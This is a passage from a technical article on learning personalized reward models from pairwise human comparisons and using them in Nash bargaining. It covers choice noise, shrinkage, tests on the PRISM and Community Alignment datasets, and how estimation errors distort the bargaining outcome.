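These values always lie between 0 and 1, and policies trained on them performed better. Using them to compare people assumes that a given increase in win probability is worth the same to everyone.

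The conversion also changes the ratios within one person's utilities, by an amount that depends on their noise. Suppose balanced comments are truly nine tenths of the way from blunt to gentle, and the average is taken over these three options, with each counted as winning half the time against itself. If the person is so noisy that gentle's raw score is only 1 above blunt's, the converted values still place balanced comments at 0.90. If the gap is 10, balanced comments fall to 0.73. For a person with no noise they fall to 0.50, because the converted values are then the person's ranking, evenly spaced. The raw scores would therefore be a better input to a bargain than the converted values, provided the raw scores are finite.

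LoRe's requirement that each person's weights be non-negative and sum to one also fixes the unit, but it ignores differences in noise between people. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) keeps the constraint but adds a personal noise parameter $\tau$, so two people can have the same weights and different noise. In its method, Bayesian pairwise merging, a person chooses A over B with probability $\sigma(w^{\top}x/\tau)$, where $w$ is the person's list of weights and $x$ lists the differences between the answers on predefined reward dimensions. The model still assumes that nobody dislikes any of the dimensions, and comparing $w$ between people assumes that everyone's weights have the same total importance.

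Their method also assumes that only the relative sizes of the differences affect choice. It divides each list of differences by its largest entry, so it predicts the same choice probability whether answer A beats B slightly on two dimensions or by ten times as much on both. If people choose more consistently when the differences are larger, the model discards information about the strength of their preferences and can misjudge the weights.

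### The zero point for each prompt

As explained earlier, comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. Fang and colleagues state more generally that comparisons determine all the scores up to one shared constant only if they connect all the options, directly or through a chain. Any group of options without a link to the rest has its own arbitrary constant. *ResponseRank* gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and computer code with code, but never poems with code. A neural network trained on it would still give a poem and a program scores that look comparable, but the difference between those scores would not be based on anyone's choices.

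The disagreement outcome must therefore be one of the options that people compare. Suppose the parties would go back to a standard assistant if they failed to agree, and its answer to a prompt is D. The developer needs comparisons between D and at least one proposed answer. If people have compared A with both B and D, the gain from D to B is the sum of the differences from D to A and from A to B. But the errors accumulate, so if each difference has an independent standard error of 0.25, the standard error of the sum is 0.35.

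An agreement about an assistant's behavior covers many prompts, and comparing D with another answer for each one would take a lot of work. Models with shared features can compute D's score from its features and the person's weights, even if nobody has compared D with anything. This is reasonable if D resembles the answers in the training data, but if D is a refusal or an empty reply, the model has to extrapolate.

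Including the disagreement outcome in the questions creates a new problem when that outcome is very bad. Most people would choose almost any sensible answer over no answer every time, so the estimated gain is infinite or set by the penalty. Intermediate options make the gain easier to estimate. To measure a difference of 6 with a standard error of 0.25, a developer needs about 6,500 direct comparisons, because the person chooses the worse option only once in 400 times. If two intermediate options divide the difference into three steps of 2, about 1,400 comparisons are enough, which is still about 20 times as many as the median annotator gave in Community Alignment.

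### Shrinkage toward the average

When a person has answered few questions, a statistician will usually combine that person's own estimate with the population average. Let $\hat d_i$ be the utility difference estimated from person $i$'s choices alone, $e_i$ its standard error, $\mu$ the average difference in the population and $V$ the variance of true differences between people. If both the errors and the true differences are normally distributed, the best estimate is

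$$\tilde d_i = k_i\,\hat d_i + (1-k_i)\,\mu, \qquad k_i = \frac{V}{V+e_i^2}.$$

Shrinkage moves person $i$'s estimate $\hat d_i$ toward the average $\mu$ by $(1-k_i)(\mu - \hat d_i)$. The shift is larger for people with less data and those whose choices are further from the average.

Suppose people prefer A to B by 1 on average, with a variance of 1. Nadia chooses A 80% of the time, which is fairly typical, while Karl chooses it 20% of the time.

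| Person | Answers | Own estimate | After shrinkage | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| Karl | 10 | −1.39 | −0.47 | 0.92 |
| Nadia | 100 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Karl | 100 | −1.39 | −1.25 | 0.14 |

When Karl and Nadia each give ten answers, shrinkage moves Karl's estimate six times as far as Nadia's and removes two thirds of his preference for B. People with strong preferences also have larger standard errors, as shown earlier, so shrinkage affects them more even when everyone answers the same number of questions.

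Shrinkage is still useful because, for ten answers with this much noise, it reduces the average squared error across the population from 0.63 to 0.38. But the benefit goes to people near the average. If the own estimates in the table are the true values, Nadia's expected squared error falls from 0.63 to 0.26, while Karl's rises to 1.08. A developer who judges the method by its average error would adopt it, even though it misrepresents the people who most need a separate utility function.

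Personalized reward models rarely apply this formula directly, but several have a similar effect. Assigning a person to a group replaces their utilities with the group's, and an encoder trained on many people tends to place an unusual newcomer near familiar types. A penalty on large weights shrinks them toward zero instead of toward an average. Shrinking all weights by the same factor would change only the person's unit, but in practice the penalty shrinks poorly measured weights more. Suppose someone cares equally about detail and warmth, but the squared standard error is 0.1 for detail and 1 for warmth. With $\mu = 0$ and $V = 1$, the formula multiplies the weight on detail by 0.91 and the weight on warmth by 0.5, so the person appears to care almost twice as much about detail.

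The assumed distribution of tastes also affects shrinkage. Fiebig and colleagues repeat a warning by Rossi, Allenby and McCulloch that a normal distribution pulls estimates for people with unusual tastes strongly toward the center, because it makes extreme tastes very unlikely. A distribution with heavier tails, such as a mixture of several normal distributions, pulls them less. The assumption stops mattering with enough data from a person, but Fiebig and colleagues caution that this may take a very large amount.

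Shen and colleagues shrink each person's estimated weights toward equal weights on every reward dimension, which is also what their method assigns to someone who has given no answers. With up to 100 comparisons, their estimates varied less between samples of the same simulated person's choices than maximum-likelihood estimates did. Yet the simulated people often preferred the outputs of models built from the maximum-likelihood weights. When they simulated choices from their own model and prior, the 90% intervals for the noise-scaled weights contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. This is better evidence of usable error bars than there is for the other latent-variable methods, but it applies only to people whose tastes follow the assumed distribution.

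### Utilities from choice noise and from lotteries

Even a perfect estimate of a person's scores might not match the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that Nash's theory uses, because annotators do not choose between lotteries.

A person's Bradley–Terry scores match their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, apart from the unit and the zero, if their impression of each option is its utility plus random error that is equally large for all pairs. *ResponseRank* argues that Bradley–Terry models capture real strength of preference because training on human feedback works, which would be surprising if the sizes of the score differences were arbitrary. It also reports simulations in which the differences learned by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model correlated with the true ones. Neither is strong evidence about individuals. Successful training shows at most that pooled scores are roughly right, and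 the simulated choices came partly from the Bradley–Terry model, in which stronger preferences produce more consistent choices by assumption.

One argument against the equivalence is that consistency also depends on how easy two options are to compare. If two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, a person may choose the correctly spelled one 99% of the time, a lead of 4.6. The same person may choose between two very different medical explanations 60% to 40%, a lead of 0.4, because the advantages of each are hard to weigh. The scores imply that avoiding the spelling mistake matters more than ten times as much as getting the better explanation, which few people would accept on reflection.

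Attitudes to risk are another reason to doubt that a person's scores are their utilities for lotteries. Suppose a person's scores for gentle, balanced and blunt comments are 4, 1 and 0, and that their utility for lotteries is the square root of the score, which gives 2, 1 and 0. The scores put balanced comments a quarter of the way from blunt to gentle, which implies that the person would prefer a 40% chance of gentle comments (and otherwise blunt ones) to balanced comments for certain. But the person would refuse that gamble, because their lottery utilities put balanced comments halfway. Both functions rank the comments identically, and choices between certain outcomes reveal only the scores, so no number of those choices could show that the person would refuse.

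*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) proves that enough choices between randomly drawn lotteries reveal a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, except for their unit and zero point. The proof assumes that the person has such utilities and chooses the preferred lottery more than half the time, but the error rate can otherwise vary from question to question in any way. The estimator picks the utility function that contradicts the fewest choices. It uses only which lottery the person chose in each question, so it doesn't treat more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preference, and it works even for a person who never makes an error.

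The guarantee is weak for small samples. With three outcomes and errors that become more common as two lotteries get closer in value, halving the permitted error multiplies the theorem's bound on the number of choices by $2^{20}$, or about a million. A developer who wants to test a reward model can ask more targeted questions. The fitted scores predict that a person is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability

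$$q = \frac{r(B)-r(C)}{r(A)-r(C)}$$

and C otherwise. The developer can vary the probability and find the point at which the person chooses the lottery half the time. If A leads C by 4 and the person is as noisy with lotteries as with ordinary choices, 25 answers near that point locate it with a standard error of about 0.10. That is enough to distinguish a quarter from a half.

Repeating this with many people would show how to use the scores. If the predicted and measured probabilities matched, a developer could use the scores directly. If the same curve related them for everyone, the developer could estimate that curve and use it to convert the scores. If they were unrelated, the developer could not get these utilities from ordinary comparisons.

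Such questions suit chatbots fairly well, since an assistant can choose at random between two ways of answering. But people may not have consistent utilities for lotteries either. A developer can check this with a fourth outcome. If B and C are worth 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale from D at 0 to A at 1, the person should be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. If the person is instead indifferent at a chance of A far from 60%, their choices do not fit the theory, and more precise measurement would not produce the utilities that bargaining requires.

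## Tests of personal reward models on real people

Nearly all the large gains described so far come from simulated people, whom researchers designed to disagree. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, record which real person made each choice. Personal reward functions have predicted the choices in these datasets slightly better than a shared function, or no better.

### The two datasets

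The PRISM researchers recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they matched samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans toward White, Western and educated people.

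Each participant completed a survey and was asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values and two about a subject that divides their community. Up to four language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant did not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two answers per turn. Reward-model researchers convert these ratings into pairwise comparisons between answers. A pseudonymous code links all of a person's ratings to each other and to their survey answers.

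Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people almost never judged the same answers. Different patterns in their choices could therefore come from their tastes or from the subjects they brought up.

Community Alignment partly solves this problem. Its 3,603 annotators, hired through a data-labeling platform, chose the best of four answers to their own prompts and to prompts the researchers supplied. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a language model wrote three of the four opening-turn answers together, with instructions to make them differ in values. The dataset keeps each annotator's choices separate. Eldagla and colleagues give the size of Community Alignment as 15,000, but that is the number of people in a separate survey described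 in the same paper.

### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

Eldagla and colleagues used both datasets to measure how much a person's own weights add to what everyone has in common. Their method, reward basis decomposition, splits the weights in two:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that a pretrained reward model computes for an answer, and the columns of $V$ are shared reward features. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, while $\delta_u$ is person $u$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward function for the whole population, so comparing accuracy with and without the deviations shows how much personalization affects it.

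The Community Alignment test used the 200 English-speaking annotators mentioned earlier and held out 20% of conversation turns. The pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and reward basis decomposition predicted about 67.0%. LoRe predicted only about 60.8%. It had fitted 99.5% of its training choices, compared with 72.5% for reward basis decomposition, so it had largely memorized them.

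The entire improvement over the pretrained model came from the shared part. Removing everyone's personal part changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points between runs. The personal part still contributed nothing measurable when the researchers dropped the penalty on large deviations, so the penalty was not the cause. It did not help even the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. On both datasets, a person's own reward function predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen other person's.

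The shared preferences, by contrast, were robust. When the researchers divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted each half separately, the first half's function predicted 67.0% of the second half's held-out choices, almost as many as the second half's own function did (67.2%).

The researchers also tested 60 newcomers, whose choices had not been used to train the shared function. It predicted 66.6% of their choices. The table shows the results after the researchers added personal weights fitted to a few of each newcomer's pairs.

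| Pairs from each newcomer | Accuracy with personal weights | Change from the shared function, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 (± 1.3) |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 (± 1.0) |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 (± 0.4) |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 (± 0.3) |

For simulated newcomers, the reward-feature model was already outperforming the pooled fit after ten comparisons, but for real newcomers, personal weights still performed worse than the shared function after 50.

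### Could the method have missed real differences?

A result like this could mean that personal differences are absent or that the method cannot detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked the second possibility by planting preferences. They first simulated 60 people, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pool of 1,200 answers. In one run, a single shared function predicted 52.2% of held-out choices, while each person's own function predicted 91.1%.

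They then compared the fitted functions with the true ones in runs that varied how distinct the simulated people were. Only about half of the fitted functions were closer to the true function of the person they were fitted to than to anyone else's. A model can therefore predict a person's choices well even when its fitted function is closer to someone else's. This matters for bargaining because the Nash product uses the function itself.

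The second control was the artificial signal in PRISM mentioned earlier. The researchers split the participants into two groups and replaced any real preference along one direction in the embedding space with opposite preferences for the two groups. Personal functions then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single function.

This planted signal was very strong, at half the length of the typical difference between two answers' embeddings. If those differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would account for about 1/64 of the length, so the planted preference was about 32 times larger. Real embeddings are less even, but the control mainly shows that the method can find one sharp division into two camps. It gives little evidence about whether the method can find many faint differences along many directions, a limit that Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge.

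The null result also comes from a single pretrained reward model, and the researchers left its embeddings unchanged. That model was trained on pooled choices, so its embeddings may lack the features on which people differ, as Barreto and colleagues suspected of their own pooled model. Linear weights cannot represent a preference for medium-length answers unless the embedding already contains a suitable feature.

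The separate survey of 15,000 people is some evidence that real differences exist. Participants chose between answers that reflected opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones, and their average positions varied widely within every country. However, each person saw only about seven prompts for each of the two value dimensions in the main analysis. With so few prompts, even identical people choosing at random would have scattered considerably, so the spread overstates lasting differences.

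### The error in LoRe's released code

While repeating LoRe's tests, Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the network with square brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward model could identify the chosen answer from the brackets alone.

The brackets were also in the test data, so held-out accuracy was about 98% and did not reveal the problem. Once the researchers formatted both answers in the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Their correspondence with Bose and colleagues supported this explanation. The code also mistakenly treated a column from inside the network as the direction in which the pretrained model scores answers, and then pulled the shared features toward that column.

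### Studies that report gains

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods, including a separate reward model for each person and variational preference learning, on three datasets. Only one of the datasets contains human choices.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% differ from the majority | How often the majority's choice matches a given person's |
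|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 existing reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The accuracy of different methods varied by as much as 36% when the users disagreed strongly. On TL;DR, all the methods, including the pooled fit, performed about equally well, except for one that did worse, which put a person's past choices in a language model's prompt. Dong and colleagues attribute the similar results to limited room for improvement. If the majority's choice already matches an annotator's 81% to 87% of the time, and people are at most 90% consistent, which Dong and colleagues assumed rather than measured, a personal model can add only three to nine points.

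*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 2,830 questions, each from a different person. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer that met a list of the person's needs and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators checked the answers against the lists, but the people who asked the questions did not choose between the answers.

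The best general model picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without any information about the person. With the list of needs, its accuracy rose to 98% to 99%, so accurate information about a person can be very useful. Methods for personalized reward models made poor use of such information. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model was the most accurate of the fine-tuned models in every subject. Adding a description of the person raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter network but lowered it in 10 of 15 with a smaller one.

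The benchmark isn't a fair test of methods that learn from repeated choices, because it has only one question per person. The paired answers also differ in more than personal fit. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and a general model can use that difference to pick out the preferred answer.

The most direct evidence from real people comes from *PRISM-X*, for which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later. They had fine-tuned one language model on the participants' pooled ratings and another that also learned a separate code for each participant. In blind trials, 530 people compared both with the original model and with one whose prompt described the participant.

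| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Average rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The personal codes added about 1.5 points on the 100-point rating scale to the 4.3 gained from pooled training. This small difference was statistically significant, but after longer conversations people ranked the two fine-tuned models first about equally often. Answer length probably does not explain the difference in ratings, since both models' first answers averaged 355 characters. The experiment did not test a model with another person's code, so it does not show whether the gain depends on having the right person's preferences. It also tested language models directly, so it produced no reward function for use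 in bargaining.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 participants compare two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used the facts 38.7% of the time and the other one 41.9% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices picked the preferred answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.8% for existing reward models. But it used the same weights for everyone, and the researchers tested it only on pairs where the participant had called one answer much better.

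### Why the results differ

Simulated people are consistent, and their preferences usually have a form that the reward model can represent, but they may not match the individuals they are based on. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated each participant from that person's profile. Its rankings, combined across all participants, reproduced the participants' overall order of the four models almost exactly. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favorite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held the conversations itself, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%. A method that does well with simulated users may be learning the tendencies of the language model that simulates them.

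A personal model's measured advantage also depends on which pairs researchers keep. Suppose people differ on one pair in ten, and a personal model predicts those pairs 14 points better than a pooled model but does equally well on the rest. Its advantage is 14 points on the contested pairs alone and 1.4 points on all pairs. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all their simulated people agreed. The 1.4-point gain that Lee and colleagues found on PRISM comes from real people, whose disagreements were not designed by researchers.

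The way researchers split the data can itself produce apparent gains. In Community Alignment, all the pairs from one choice share the same winning response. If researchers assign pairs to training and testing at random, that response can appear in both, and a trained model can memorize it. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole turns, and whole prompts in their simulated data.

A test can miss a gain from personalization if the training data contains too little personal information. When Ryan and colleagues added written personas to a reward model, its accuracy hardly changed. But only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training examples and 59% of those from PRISM came with a persona, because the other users had supplied too little data.

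### How often people repeat their own choices

No model can predict the part of a person's choices that changes from one occasion to the next. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured this inconsistency by asking ten participants to judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

This does not mean that the best possible accuracy is 68%. If a person makes their more frequent choice with probability $q$, the best prediction is right with probability $q$, while two choices agree with probability

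$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If $q$ is the same for every pair, an agreement of 68% implies that $q = 0.8$, so a perfect model would be right 80% of the time. At the other extreme, the person could be certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Agreement would again be 68%, but a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. The limit on a model's accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80%.

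If that range applied to Community Alignment, the shared function's 67% would leave 1 to 13 points for personal preferences to explain. This estimate is rough because the 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, which gives it a standard error of at least five points, and it counts a change to "about the same" as disagreement. Consistency also depends on the task. For InstructGPT, even different contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time.

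People are not fully consistent even within one sitting. In PRISM-X, participants rated four models and then ranked them, and they ranked their highest-rated model first 68.8% of the time. Excluding ties, the ratings and rankings agreed on roughly 78% of pairs.

Some changes in a person's answers may reflect a real change of mind. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which repeated moral scenarios to see how often people changed their answers, lists genuine change, passing moods and unrecorded influences as possible causes. A single session records only what someone chose that day, so it cannot distinguish these causes. The broad wishes of PRISM's participants were more stable. After two years, 92% agreed that their written description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

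*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped the preferences they had given. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change on the usual quality measures.

### What held-out accuracy does not measure

Held-out accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on how much higher. Suppose one model of a person scores gentle, balanced and blunt comments on a poem 2, 1 and 0, and a second model cubes those scores to get 8, 1 and 0. Both models predict the same winner for every pair, so they have the same accuracy on any test. But the first model puts the balanced comments halfway between the other two, while the second puts them only one eighth of the way from blunt to gentle.

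One test by Eldagla and colleagues used a single shared feature, so the personal part of the model could only strengthen, weaken or reverse a person's preferences. Strengthening or weakening them never changes which answer scores higher, so only reversals could affect accuracy, and these occurred in 13 of 1,000 personal fits. The lack of a gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that people have the same cardinal utilities.

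Accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model selects answers. Ma and colleagues had six general reward models each choose the best of 16 answers. Another language model then graded the chosen answers against the person's needs. The least accurate reward model (49% to 59%) came second, while one with an accuracy of 63% to 67% came last.

Calibration is a more informative test because it compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. In the poem example, the first model predicts that the person chooses gentle over balanced comments 73% of the time, while the second predicts 99.9%. Repeating the question would soon show which is right.

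Researchers would have to check calibration for each person separately. If a model predicts that each person has a 73% chance of choosing an answer, but half the people choose it 88% of the time and the other half 58%, the model is perfectly calibrated on average and wrong about every individual. Estimating one person's actual rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 80 choices for which the model predicts 73%. Good calibration shows only that the scores match the person's choice noise, which may not measure strength of preference.

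Another test is to fit a person's reward function twice, using choices from two different days, and see whether the ratios of utility differences agree. The comparison should use scores rather than weights, since very different weights can produce similar scores. In Eldagla and colleagues' test, the reward directions for two halves of the population had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. Shrinkage can make a person's two fits agree by pulling both toward the population average, so the test is convincing only if the two functions resemble each other more than they resemble other people's.

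Researchers can also compare a reward model's scores with how strongly people say they prefer an answer, which PRISM's sliders already record. If someone rated three answers 90, 60 and 30, the model should score the middle one about halfway between the other two. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* cautions that sliders take more effort to use than rankings and that their ratings are harder to compare between people. The difficulty of comparing people doesn't matter for Nash bargaining. A more serious problem is that people may not treat equal distances on a slider as equal differences in value.

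PRISM-X includes a second measure, the most that participants said they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. The model with the highest bid also had the highest rating in 72.3% of cases. The payments were hypothetical, so participants had no strong reason to answer carefully.

The small repeat study gives early evidence on whether people repeat their choices more consistently when they state a stronger preference. People who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". If every pair within a category had the same lead, those leads would be about 1.7 and 0.9 under the Bradley–Terry model. But the 15-point difference between the percentages has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

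## Bargaining with learned reward functions

Tests on real people have mostly measured which answer a person chooses, so nobody knows how accurately a fitted reward function captures the ratios of a person's utility differences. Some errors in these functions leave a bargain unchanged, but others change its outcome even though they are modest.

### One bargain under four sets of numbers

Two people must choose one of three behaviors for a shared assistant. X is worth 10 to the first person and 3 to the second, Y is worth 6 to each, and Z is worth 3 to the first and 9 to the second. If they don't agree, both get 0, and they cannot use lotteries. The products of the gains are 30, 36 and 27, so the Nash solution is Y. The utilitarian choice is X, whose gains sum to 13, compared with 12 for each of the others.

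| Numbers used | Product for X | Product for Y | Product for Z | Nash choice | Utilitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 30 | 36 | 27 | Y | X |
| Second person's utilities times 3 | 90 | 108 | 81 | Y | Z |
| First person's disagreement value set at 2.5 instead of 0 | 22.5 | 21 | 4.5 | X | X |
| Both people's utilities moved halfway to their average | 39.2 | 36 | 33.8 | X | X |

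The second row shows what happens when a developer misjudges how noisy a person's choices are. The error multiplies every product by 3, so the Nash choice stays the same, but the utilitarian choice changes from X to Z.

In the third row, the developer overestimates the first person's fallback, which is how well they would do without an agreement. This cuts their gain from Y by 42% but their gain from X by only 25%, so X is chosen. Any overestimate above 2 has this effect, while an underestimate of more than 3 would lead to Z. A person therefore gets a better deal when their fallback is overestimated. Such errors are likely when the fallback is unlike the answers in the training data.

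The last row shows the effect of shrinkage. Moving both people's utilities 29% of the way toward their average is enough to change the Nash choice to X. If they moved the whole way, both people would have utilities of 6.5, 6 and 6 for X, Y and Z, and the product would rank the outcomes by average utility. Shrinkage therefore gradually turns the Nash rule into the utilitarian one, and it brings back the dependence on each person's unit. For example, if the developer first triples the second person's utilities and then moves both people's halfway to the new average, the products are 90, 135 and 189, and the Nash choice is Z.

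### Random error does not cancel

Random errors mostly cancel in a sum, so the total of 1,000 noisy gains is usually close to the true total. They don't cancel in a product. The outcome with the largest product of gains is also the one with the largest sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm flattens as gains grow. Underestimating a gain by 1 therefore lowers its logarithm by more than overestimating it by 1 raises it. If the true gain is $g$ and the estimate $\hat g$ is right on average with variance $v$, then

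$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \hat g] \approx \ln g - \frac{v}{2g^2}.$$

When a gain is estimated with a standard error of 1, its estimated logarithm is too low by 0.005 on average if the true gain is 10, and by 0.056 if the true gain is 3. The distortion is largest for the people who gain least from an outcome.

Suppose there is a fourth outcome, W, worth 2 to the first person and 19 to the second. The product of these gains is 38, so W is slightly better than Y by the Nash rule. Suppose also that every estimated gain is exactly 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The average logarithm of the product then falls from 3.64 to 3.49 for W, but only from 3.58 to 3.56 for Y. With these two people, the estimates put W ahead of Y half the time. A larger population makes the wrong choice more likely: with 500 people of each type and all 1,000 gains multiplied together, the estimates put W ahead only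 about 1% of the time.

If the errors are independent, the estimated product is still correct on average. But for a large group, that average depends on rare cases in which the estimate is enormous, and a developer with one set of estimates will almost never get such a case.

Small gains cause a second problem, because the Nash solution excludes any outcome that leaves someone worse off than disagreement. Suppose 100 people would each gain 1 from an outcome, and the developer measures each gain with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.5. There is a 90% chance that at least one person appears to lose, and the outcome would then be ruled out even though everyone gains from it.

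A developer could correct the logarithms by adding $v/(2g^2)$ back, but they would need to know the variance, and few personalized models come with usable error bars. The correction would often be large. For the median annotator in Community Alignment, a model with six weights has a typical standard error of about 0.75. If the true gain is 1.39, the logarithm is too low by about 0.15, which has the same effect as cutting the gain by 14%.

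### Which rules the comparisons can support

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even with unlimited data. They consider rules that combine everyone's rewards for an answer into one number, $f(r_1(y),\dots,r_N(y))$, and rank the answers by it. Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, so many sets of reward functions fit the same data equally well. Their proposition states that $f$ must be affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) if it ranks the answers the same way for all of these sets. This excludes the Nash product and max-min.

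For the proof, let $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ be the lists of everyone's rewards for two answers. Adding a constant to each person's rewards does not change anyone's choices, so it must not change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues argue that, if the answers cover a wide enough range of rewards, the gap $f(\mathbf b)-f(\mathbf a)$ can then depend only on the differences $\mathbf b-\mathbf a$, so it can be written as $h(\mathbf b-\mathbf a)$. Setting $\mathbf a=\mathbf 0$ gives $f(\mathbf b)=f(\mathbf 0)+h(\mathbf b)$, so $h(\mathbf s+\mathbf t)=h(\mathbf s)+h(\mathbf t)$. Every continuous function with this property is linear. The cube of a sum gives the same ranking as the sum but is not affine, so strictly speaking the result is that the ranking must match that of some weighted sum.

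In the example, adding 10 to the first person's scores changes the products to 60, 96 and 117, so the product rule picks Z. Adding 10 to the second person's scores instead changes them to 130, 96 and 57, so the rule picks X. Max-min makes the same choices as the product rule in both cases, while the sum picks X every time.

A defender of the Nash rule can reply that bargaining uses each person's gain over a disagreement outcome D, not their raw score. If people have compared D with the other options, person $i$'s gain from $y$ is $r_i(y)-r_i(D)$, and the arbitrary constant cancels. The product of these gains then gives the same ranking for every set of reward functions that fits the data. The proposition does not cover this product because the product depends on the rewards for D as well as those for $y$. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge the same exception for the Borda count, which also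 uses rewards for other answers.

They add that this dependence on other answers causes the Borda count's problems, such as a ranking that changes with how often each answer appears in the data. The Nash product has a milder version of the problem, because its ranking depends on D (third row of the table) but would not change if more copies of Z were added to the data. D is also a single outcome that the parties can discuss, while the Borda count depends on a mix of answers that is partly accidental. So the reply succeeds if everyone has compared D with at least one other option, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

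The proposition also gives less support to average utility than it seems to, because it assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, which fixes the unit of each person's rewards. If noise differs from person to person in unknown ways, each person's rewards have an arbitrary unit as well as an arbitrary constant. The sum then fails the same test, since tripling the second person's scores changes the option with the highest sum from X to Z. The only weighted sums that pass put all the weight on one person. The product of gains over D still passes. Zhong and colleagues describe the same trade-off for raw utilities, where, among a standard family of welfare rules, only the Nash product is independent of each person's unit and only the utilitarian sum is independent of each person's zero.

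In training, tripling the scale of one person's utility function triples the product but not the penalty for moving away from the system's earlier behavior, so the system would move further. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms avoids this, because tripling a scale only adds a constant to the sum.

### Systems that have combined learned rewards

Zhong and colleagues come closest to Nash bargaining with learned rewards. Their method uses comparisons labeled by party, where a party is a person or a group of stakeholders. It describes each answer by $d$ known features and assumes that every party's reward function is a combination of $r$ shared directions. After estimating the directions and each party's weights together, it constructs a confidence set around each party's reward function. It scores each policy by the lowest Nash product consistent with these sets and picks the policy with the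 highest score.

With $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, the error in a party's estimated rewards is, with probability $1-\delta$ and up to a constant, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Adding parties shrinks the middle term, which comes from learning the shared directions, but not the $r^2$ that comes from learning each party's own weights. The loss in Nash welfare has the same bound, multiplied by a factor that grows as the data become less informative about the best policy. The bounds for the utilitarian and max-min rules have the same form.

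*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists this method as "Pessimistic Nash Bargaining", but the method's main version doesn't multiply gains over a disagreement point. It adds the fixed constant described earlier to each score and multiplies the results. The constant must be larger than any score the model allows. If the utilities in the example were raw scores, the constant would have to exceed 10, which would change the choice from Y to X, as any constant above 6 does. The constant also keeps every value away from zero, where errors distort a product most. Zhong and colleagues define a bargaining version with a disagreement value for each party, but their error bounds are for the version with the constant.

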